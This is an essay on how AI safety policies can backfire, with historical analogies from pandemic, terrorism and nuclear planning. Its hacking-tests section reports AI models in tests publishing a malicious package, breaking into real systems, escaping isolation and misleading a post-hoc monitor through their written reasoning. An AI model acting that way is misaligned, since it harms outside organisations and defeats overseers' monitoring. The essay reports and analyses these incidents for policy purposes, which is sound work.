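Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users want. This should make an AI takeover less likely, since a system that shares people's goals has no reason to seize power from them. But a system that reliably does what people want could also do what a terrorist or a would-be dictator wants.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) study this conflict for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that large-scale misuse depends on alignment, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that doesn't follow instructions. The size of the conflict varies with the alignment technique.

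In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something like honesty or power-seeking, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns as the model runs. The same method can make a model less honest or more power-seeking. It requires access to the model's internal activity. Anyone can get that access with an open model, but with a closed model only the developer can, or a thief who has stolen the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves).

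Most chatbots learn how to behave from feedback. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A variant called constitutional AI replaces people's judgements with a model's. Developers use both methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness helps prevent misuse, but helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack. Harmlessness is also fragile, because users keep finding prompts that get around it and a small amount of further training can remove it.

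Corrigibility means that people can correct a system or change its goals. This lets developers fix goals they got wrong, but it also lets the wrong people repurpose the system if they gain control. A system that resisted them might also resist its rightful owners.

Robustness looks better than the others. A robust system behaves as intended even on unusual inputs, including prompts written to trick it. Robustness would make misuse harder, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for it to help a malicious user. But a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

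They also argue that the conflict is avoidable in principle, because it depends on whose goals the system serves. An AGI that served only its owners could crush everyone else's interests, but if it served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody left to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers might achieve enough of it to prevent a takeover without giving any user full control. For example, a system might pursue only limited goals, or keep its goals fixed when its user's plans change.

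In practice, anyone with enough access to a model can retrain it, whoever it originally served. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. They acknowledge that this effect is supported only by argument, although users have been observed getting past safeguards many times.

Alignment research is still worth doing, since a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous even if no human could misuse it. But these tradeoffs are a reason to combine it with measures that reduce both dangers, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call "uniform improvements". They suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, making developers liable for harm, and having them check who their customers are. They think governance measures can usually reduce one danger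 without increasing the other, though publishing the weights of powerful models may be an exception.

### Competing meanings of alignment

Researchers use the word "alignment" for several aims, and progress on one can set back another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three such aims: making models do their tasks reliably, preventing bad effects on society, and avoiding an AI takeover. For example, a model that invents fewer facts will spread less misinformation, but the same improvement could also make a model with bad goals better at pursuing them. Someone worried about takeover might therefore want extra precautions before welcoming the improvement.

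One could object that these aims mostly agree in practice, and Jha and colleagues grant that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves all of them. But they argue that even a shared project like outside testing requires people to choose what to test. An audit for racial bias won't reveal whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and an official who asks only for an "alignment audit" might get the wrong kind.

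The paper doesn't measure how often the aims conflict. It proposes that researchers check, for instance, whether methods that reduce invented facts also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers. Until someone tests this, the conflict is supported only by argument.

### A single Western AGI project

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their leading AI companies into one project. The project would have no Western rivals to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. The danger is that whoever ran it would have far more power than any one company has now.

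Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the safety benefit of a single project less certain than it looks. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

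The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. Pooling computing power in a single project might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might respond by creating its own single project, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. A large project could also be slow and bureaucratic. The effect on security is also unclear, because one project would have fewer systems to protect but would be a much more tempting target.

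The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would make it easier for a small group to keep exclusive access to advanced AI, which could help it stage a coup. No competitor would have a similar system, and the project wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals. Fewer outside experts would also be able to discover a "secret loyalty", hidden behaviour that makes an AI serve one person or group.

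Supporters could reply that careful design would limit this power. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require openness about what the models can do, and ban the project from lobbying politicians. Forethought doubts that these limits would last, because a project without competitors could abandon its own rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Supporters might also say that every additional project gives someone another chance to build an AI that nobody can control, and that a single project would probably move more slowly.

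Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", but it stresses how uncertain this is. No government has tried it, so all of the effects are predicted by argument. An official who thinks a merger is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of takeover by similar amounts should treat the expected change in that risk as about zero, and the risk of a power seizure will then count for more. An official who is confident that a merger would slow dangerous development could reasonably disagree.

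Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a different design, in which several governments develop AGI together. Shared control might make a coup harder, because more governments could notice and object, but it would depend on those governments cooperating.

### Chip export controls

Companies train advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips, and the best of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China to limit Chinese access to the most advanced AI. But the restrictions may lead Chinese companies to switch to Chinese chips, giving domestic chipmakers the money and experience to improve. The United States could then lose its influence over China's supply of computing power, and it might need that influence later.

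*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to the early rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. Chinese developers made up for limited hardware with models that needed less computing power. Companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals.

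Recent evidence suggests that the controls slow China down. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. In early December the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax said a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its new M4 model, and rated the model 50 out of 100. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

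Recent evidence also points to substitution. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in a Korean article whose title translates as *China Speeds Up AI Development With Domestic Chips*, draws on Chinese state media to describe several models trained on Chinese hardware. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei chips to train a model with 285 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The delivery company Meituan used 50,000 Chinese chips to train another model. Investors expect more substitution, and Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in companies that supply Chinese chipmakers surged.

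Both effects are observed, but their causes are harder to establish. Meituan finished its training in June, so the November rule can't be the reason, although the earlier controls might be. The Chinese government was also supporting its own technology companies through industrial policy. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, points out that the Americans moved against smuggled chips, rented chips, and the training of Chinese models on the answers of American ones, all in the same month. Any slowdown in 2027 could therefore have more than one cause.

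Export controls still slow Chinese companies down if the substitutes they use are fewer or weaker than the chips they would otherwise have bought. The controls would backfire if China eventually had more computing power than it would have had without them, or if the United States lost its influence just before it mattered most. Both possibilities have been argued but not demonstrated. How much they matter also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. A delay now is worth most if dangerous AI is a year or two away, while a stronger Chinese chip industry matters more if it is fifteen years away, so an official should say which period the appraisal covers.

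Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest intervention but a weak way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because people can get those abilities through open models and online access without the chips needed to train them. People who support the controls to keep an American lead are relying on a different mechanism from those who support them to prevent terrorism, and the evidence on Chinese training runs is mainly relevant to the American lead.

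### Hacking tests that reached real systems

Companies and governments test AI models for hacking ability so they can prepare safeguards before release. In 2026, some of these tests harmed outsiders. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth.

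In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

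These harms have been observed, but an official considering mandatory tests needs to know whether they are a true backfire or an operational error. In a true backfire, the feature that makes a policy useful also causes the harm, so removing the harm would remove much of the benefit. People could fix an operational error and keep the benefit.

Much of the evidence points to an operational error. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A test can measure hacking ability without a connection to real companies. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated.

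Anthropic revised that view in September. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly. These are faults in the model, not in the policy of testing it. Earlier safety checks had missed how serious they were, so the accident also gave developers information they needed.

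Anthropic traced part of the problem to its decision to leave some training exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5. The exercises rewarded a model for giving up when a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. This is an observed example of the conflict that Jha and colleagues describe between doing tasks well and behaving safely. But the conflict may have been avoidable, because Anthropic now doubts that the exercises caused the laziness and calls leaving them out a mistake.

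Even well-run tests create some risk. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and tell it to attack, so a containment failure does more damage than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error can't explain that incident.

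OpenAI had a similar accident in July. Its models found an unknown flaw, got out of an environment the company believed was isolated, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the models properly. That seems right, but isolation will get harder as models get better at finding unknown flaws.

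The four Anthropic incidents are therefore best treated as operational errors that exposed a fault in the models. They are a good argument for rules about how to test, but a weak one against testing itself. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which stop a run in progress, reliably caught this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify them as having no real stakes. When the investigators hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. These results come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company has commissioned an independent one from the research organisation METR.

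### A checklist of routes to harm

An official can use the questions below on any proposed AI policy, whatever threat it was designed to address. If an answer is "yes", the official should add another scenario to the comparison, note whether the evidence is observed, modelled or argued, and check whether a change to the policy would prevent the harm. A "yes" isn't a reason to reject the policy.

| Route to harm | Question | A change that might help |
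|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Would fewer people or organisations be able to resist whoever controls the most powerful AI? | Give the new powers an expiry date and keep some competitors in business |
| Secrecy | Would fewer outsiders be able to find faults or expose abuse? | Give independent investigators access and protect whistleblowers |
| Racing | Would a rival company or country respond by speeding up or taking more risks? | Negotiate matching limits before acting alone |
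| Dual use | Could an attacker use the same tool, research or test? | Control access to the most dangerous parts and isolate the tests |
| Lost defenders | Would people who protect others lose access, and could attackers find a substitute sooner? | Guarantee access for defenders and give notice before withdrawing a model |

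## What happened when governments planned around one disaster

Advanced AI is so new that most of the side effects people fear from AI policies are still predictions. Governments have prepared for pandemics, hurricanes and nuclear war for much longer. Several concentrated on one disaster and then faced another, and their plans went wrong in two ways.

A plan fails to transfer if it doesn't help in the disaster that happens. For example, a town that builds a flood barrier is as exposed to wildfire as it was before. A plan backfires if it makes another disaster more likely or more harmful. If the town pays for the barrier by closing its fire station, the next wildfire will do more damage. Which failure occurred depends on how the second disaster would have gone without the plan. The plan failed to transfer if the disaster would have gone much the same, and it backfired if people would have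 been better off.

The remedies differ too. If the barrier just doesn't help with fires, the town can keep it and prepare for fires as well. But if the town gave up its fire station to pay for the barrier, it has to reconsider the funding. In a table of weighted differences between the plan and doing nothing, a failure to transfer is a zero in the other scenario, and a backfire is a negative number.

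### British planning for influenza

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes in unusual detail how preparation for one disaster failed to transfer to another. From 2005 until the eve of the pandemic, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. They had reasons for this. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him that the chance of a pandemic in any year was about 3%, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that 750,000 people might die.

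That number came from a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of a disaster. Officials use such scenarios to work out how much capacity the country needs, not to predict what will happen. They leave out events they consider too unlikely, which in 2014 and 2016 meant anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

Only two of these scenarios covered infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. In the table below, "casualties" are people who are harmed but survive.

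| Year | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Other new disease deaths | Other new disease casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 figures, influenza kills 4,100 times as many people as the other disease. Some of that gap comes from the responses officials assumed, not from the diseases. They estimated influenza deaths without any countermeasures because they couldn't predict how well those would work against an unknown virus. For the other disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people each patient might have infected) would bring the outbreak under control.

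Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003 but never became a pandemic. The government's advisers on dangerous pathogens thought an event of that size was likely, and warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department planned as if an outbreak of any new disease other than influenza would stay small.

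The UK also assumed that preparing for influenza would prepare it for any pandemic, an idea summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Its only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. The strategy was based on half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. It considered containing a new virus almost certainly impossible, so it planned for coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

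Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios because it was a coronavirus, like SARS, but spread on the scale of pandemic influenza. The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as it had to use it. The health service already routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them during small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but nobody had planned how to do this for millions of people. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which covers the inquiry's November 2026 report on testing, a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had halted widespread community testing by March. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) puts the country's death toll from Covid-19 at more than 200,000.

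The main failure was that planning for influenza didn't transfer to the coronavirus. It didn't make the virus more dangerous, but it may have backfired in one respect, by giving false reassurance. Between 2008 and 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, but the government never provided it, and Hallett isn't satisfied that it ever existed. Officials who believe a plan exists have less reason to write one, though nobody can say how much more they would have done otherwise.

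### What the inquiry blamed

Hallett identifies five flaws in how officials assessed risk:

- They relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely it was.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease and gave little thought to stopping its spread.
- They overlooked how one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response.
- They neglected long-term risks, such as poor public health, and the people most vulnerable to a pandemic or to the measures against it.
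- They didn't connect the assessment of risk to what the country could actually do, such as test people and trace their contacts.

The third flaw was expensive. Officials hadn't considered a lockdown in advance, so nobody had examined its side effects. In 2022, a government board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in UK economic output between February and April 2020. It also noted that official risk assessments still didn't fully cover the risks of such measures.

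Only the first flaw is about relying on one scenario, and it may explain only part of the failure. Hancock told the inquiry that preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus was a much smaller error than having no plan to prevent a disastrous pandemic. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months, so he had an interest in calling it a longstanding mistake, but his argument has merit. A serious plan to suppress influenza would have needed mass testing, contact tracing and perhaps border checks, much of which would have helped against Covid-19.

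The two errors may also be connected. If officials had planned for a large SARS-like pandemic alongside influenza, they might have asked why contact tracing was the standard response to one disease and almost absent from the plans for the other. Hallett describes the planning for the two diseases as disconnected and says she never received an adequate explanation for the difference.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended using few scenarios. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. She said it was better to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. That approach is reasonable if the chosen scenarios reveal the capabilities that matter, but in this case neither scenario revealed the need for contact tracing on a national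 scale.

Hallett rejects some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it, because SARS and the later MERS outbreak had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people. Officials could have included a pandemic coronavirus in their planning even though they couldn't have known when one would appear.

### Why the right ranking led to the wrong plan

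Hallett writes that influenza "was – and remains – the greatest risk". The mistake was to infer that a country prepared for the greatest risk would also be prepared for lesser ones.

That inference is unsound because pandemics differ in kind as well as severity. A barrier that holds back a five-metre flood will also hold back a three-metre one, but antiviral drugs that work against influenza may do nothing against a coronavirus, and masks are little use against a disease that spreads through drinking water. A country can therefore have far more of one kind of protection than it needs and none of another.

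An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice between policies. Suppose an influenza pandemic would kill 800,000 people and a coronavirus pandemic would kill 200,000. A government can afford either a stockpile of influenza drugs or a national testing system. The drugs would save 20,000 lives in an influenza pandemic and none in a coronavirus pandemic. The testing system would save 15,000 lives in an influenza pandemic and 50,000 in a coronavirus pandemic.

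An influenza pandemic would put four times as many lives at stake as a coronavirus pandemic, but the drugs would save only 5,000 more lives than testing if it happened. In a coronavirus pandemic, testing would save 50,000 more lives than the drugs. The government should therefore choose testing as long as a coronavirus pandemic is more than a tenth as likely as an influenza pandemic, even though an official who looked only at the deadlier disease would buy the drugs.

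People can make the same mistake about AI. Even if an AI takeover would be worse than any other AI disaster, preparing for it doesn't necessarily cover the rest. For example, a test that detects whether a model is disobeying its developers won't detect a coup plotted by developers whose model obeys them.

### Changes since Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and instead assess a wider range of scenarios, across different risks and within each kind of risk. It also recommended that they consider prevention, knock-on effects and vulnerable people.

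In its formal response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning shouldn't rest on one such scenario in isolation, and said its guidance already requires departments to generate several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for developing general emergency capabilities. This compromise makes sense for deciding how much capability to build, since a very severe scenario can show how many hospital beds or emergency workers a country might need. But such a scenario is a poor guide to which kinds of capability to build, because that depends on how disasters differ from one another.

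The government also promised that by 2026 it would pilot a way of assessing risks by how prepared the country is for them instead of how likely they are. It declined to write a single UK-wide strategy for all major emergencies because it thought one would be unwieldy and hard to fit with the powers of the devolved governments.

In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy. The new strategy covers five routes of spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The reasonable worst case is still a respiratory pandemic, with 840,000 deaths if nobody tries to control it. To avoid merely preparing for Covid-19 again, officials based a national rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, on a different disease. A statement published by Parliament says the exercise used a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause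 mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

These reforms are incomplete. England's part of the strategy (UK Government, 2026), published with about £1 billion of funding for health protection, is a plan for building capabilities, not for responding to a pandemic. Under it, officials are due to start adapting their response plan for respiratory diseases to the other four routes of transmission in 2026. If they change too little, they risk repeating the old mistake, since controlling mosquitoes has little in common with handing out masks.

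Planning for a wider range of pandemics still leaves out combinations of emergencies. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) concludes that most British plans are out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that happen together or cause one another.

### Terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reorganised its emergency planning around terrorism. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the national response to disasters, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department helped develop 15 scenarios for national planning, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that almost three-quarters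 of the department's grant money for emergency workers that year was for programmes that explicitly focused on terrorism.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the next month, flooding most of New Orleans and killing more than a thousand people. Many survivors waited days for help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) that the reorganisation had badly weakened FEMA. If he is right, the focus on terrorism backfired by taking money, attention and experienced staff away from preparing for natural disasters.

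However, the GAO also reported that about 30 of the 36 capabilities the department had drawn from its scenarios would be useful in natural disasters as well as attacks. Evacuating a city or treating large numbers of injured people is much the same job whatever the cause. A lopsided list of scenarios can still produce broad preparations, as British officials had hoped planning for influenza would.

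The government still prepared for hurricanes while it focused on terrorism. In 2004, officials rehearsed the response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. A House of Representatives committee, in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), blamed every level of government for the response to Katrina, including local and state officials who ordered a full evacuation too late. Much of the flooding happened because badly designed floodwalls gave way, which had nothing to do with the focus on terrorism. That focus probably made the response worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

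### Nuclear weapons on alert

During the Cold War, American commanders feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. For much of the 1960s they kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times, so that the Soviet Union could never be sure of destroying them all. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan uses military records to show how such precautions created dangers of their own.

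One of the bombers used to circle above an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that a crash onto the station itself could have cut off both the radar and the plane. That would have looked to commanders in the United States like the attack they were expecting.

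He also describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for the start of a war instead. Pilots there were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

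These are backfires in the full sense, because the readiness that protected the bombers from a surprise attack also caused the accidents. The air force could remove the danger only by giving up some of that readiness, and it stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine alert after the Thule crash. Defenders can reply that the alerts helped to deter a Soviet attack, which would have been far worse than any of these accidents, but nobody can test that claim. None of the accidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, so Sagan's evidence shows that the alerts added a risk but not whether they did more harm than good.

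### Biodefence and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. If so, the attacker got both his material and his skill from a programme meant to protect Americans against biological weapons. This would be a true backfire, because the danger would have come from the protective work itself, as scientists can't easily test an anthrax vaccine without anthrax.

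The attribution is open to doubt. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case. Investigators had linked the spores to a flask in his care by comparing genetic mutations. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed that work in 2011 and found that the results were consistent with the flask being the source, but said that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. An official who cites the case as a backfire should say that Ivins's responsibility for the attacks is disputed.

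The government reacted to the letters by spending much more on biodefence, which gave more people access to dangerous organisms. The GAO told Congress in 2007 that the number of American laboratories with the highest level of containment had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. The expansion may still have been worthwhile, because the same laboratories can study natural diseases, but the GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories.

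### Asteroids, largest first

Concentrating on the worst case worked well in the search for dangerous asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, any of which could cause a worldwide disaster if it hit. NASA reached the target a couple of years late. By then Congress had told it to find, by 2020, 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. When that deadline passed, astronomers had found fewer than half of them.

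The early focus on large asteroids did little harm because telescopes searching for them also find smaller ones, and because searching doesn't make an impact more likely. Astronomers could also estimate how many large asteroids were still undiscovered. As that number fell, searching for more of them became less useful, so astronomers could tell when to make smaller asteroids the main target. British pandemic planners had no similar way to tell when they had done enough about influenza.

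In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They supported the asteroid surveys but argued against building a deflection system before anyone had found an asteroid that required one.

By a common estimate, an asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in any one century is about 1 in 5,000. A deflection system that removed this risk completely would still do more harm than good if it created a greater than 1 in 5,000 chance per century that somebody would cause an equally bad impact on purpose. The surveys strengthen the case for waiting. If astronomers have found 90% of the large asteroids and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century, the natural risk falls to about 1 in 50,000, and a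 smaller chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit.

A good reply to Sagan and Ostro is that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker would need a suitable asteroid and years of precise steering, in view of other countries' telescopes, and any country capable of this could build nuclear missiles instead. The chance of misuse may therefore be tiny, but so is the natural risk. In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid that posed no threat to Earth, and changed its orbit around a larger one.

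### Hindsight and selection

People often judge failed plans unfairly because they know what happened next. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and asked everyone how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. People who read about British pandemic planning today know that the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, but in 2019 that was one possibility among many.

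Warnings from before the disaster are better evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced them. Hallett quotes several. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser told the prime minister that officials didn't consistently use their risk assessment to decide how to prevent disasters. His successor wrote in July 2019 that the assessment didn't properly capture the links between risks. These warnings show that people could see weaknesses in the method at the time, but not that anyone should have predicted Covid-19.

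Selection bias is harder to correct. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so there are thousands of pages of evidence about plans that failed and perhaps almost none about plans that worked. If an influenza pandemic had struck in 2020, the 2011 strategy might have looked farsighted, at least in its choice of disease. The cases here are well known, not randomly sampled, so we can't use them to estimate how often a narrow focus goes wrong. They do show that both kinds of failure happen, even to experienced officials with large budgets.

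Applying these lessons to AI requires more caution, because there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. But that seems more likely to make it riskier to plan around a single scenario than to make it safer. If experts who had studied influenza for decades could mistake it for a model of all pandemics, people who have never seen an AI takeover could easily choose an unrepresentative version of one.

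A supporter of judging AI policy by one catastrophe could answer that Britain survived Covid-19 and was able to learn from it. If an AI takeover would be permanent, preventing it might be worth being badly prepared for every disaster from which people can recover. This is a strong answer when preparations for one disaster simply don't help with others, but it is much weaker when those preparations make a permanent dictatorship more likely.

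## How to estimate the catastrophe's probability and use the estimate

The weight that answer deserves depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Nobody can measure that probability, but an official may only need to know whether it is above or below a switch point, where the best policy changes. In the invented table, the best policy changes from open access to staged rules at about 11%, and from staged rules to central control at about 42%.

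If the plausible range crosses a switch point, the official can compare how much worse each mistake would be. Suppose 5% and 20% seem equally plausible. Compared with open access, staged rules have an expected loss about 13 higher at 5% but 19.5 lower at 20%, so they are the better choice. Using the average probability, 12.5%, gives the same answer.

An official who uses someone else's estimate should find out which event it describes, what period it covers and what the forecaster assumed governments would do. If a forecaster thinks takeover is unlikely only because they expect strict regulation, citing their figure as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

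### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

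For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts did this twice. For "business as usual" they assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and for "pragmatic mitigations" they assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks:

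| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems with goals that conflict with people's) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

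The misalignment figures of 17% and 9% lie on either side of the 11% switch point, but they are for a $100 billion loss, so neither can serve as the probability of takeover. An AI system with bad goals could do that much damage, about a third of 1% of what the US economy produces in a year, without coming close to taking over.

### Whether one risk dominates

The 18 risks with at least a 10% chance each overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the attack would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between developers might have helped to cause it. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if the experts were mostly thinking of the same few disasters under different names, the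 overall chance could be little higher than 21.5%, the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

An official who treated these risks as separate scenarios and added up their weighted differences would count some disasters two or three times. The official should first divide the future into scenarios that can't happen together, with probabilities that add up to 100%, as in the invented table.

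The survey gives little support to the idea that one risk outweighs all the others. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. Mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe by 7 to 10 percentage points for every risk in the table above. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three biggest worries, only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

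Someone who cares mainly about extinction could fairly object that the top level of the scale includes both the death of everyone and a very large financial loss. If one of the 24 risks had far higher stakes than the rest, the scale would not show it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with permanent authoritarian rule, which they suggest might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

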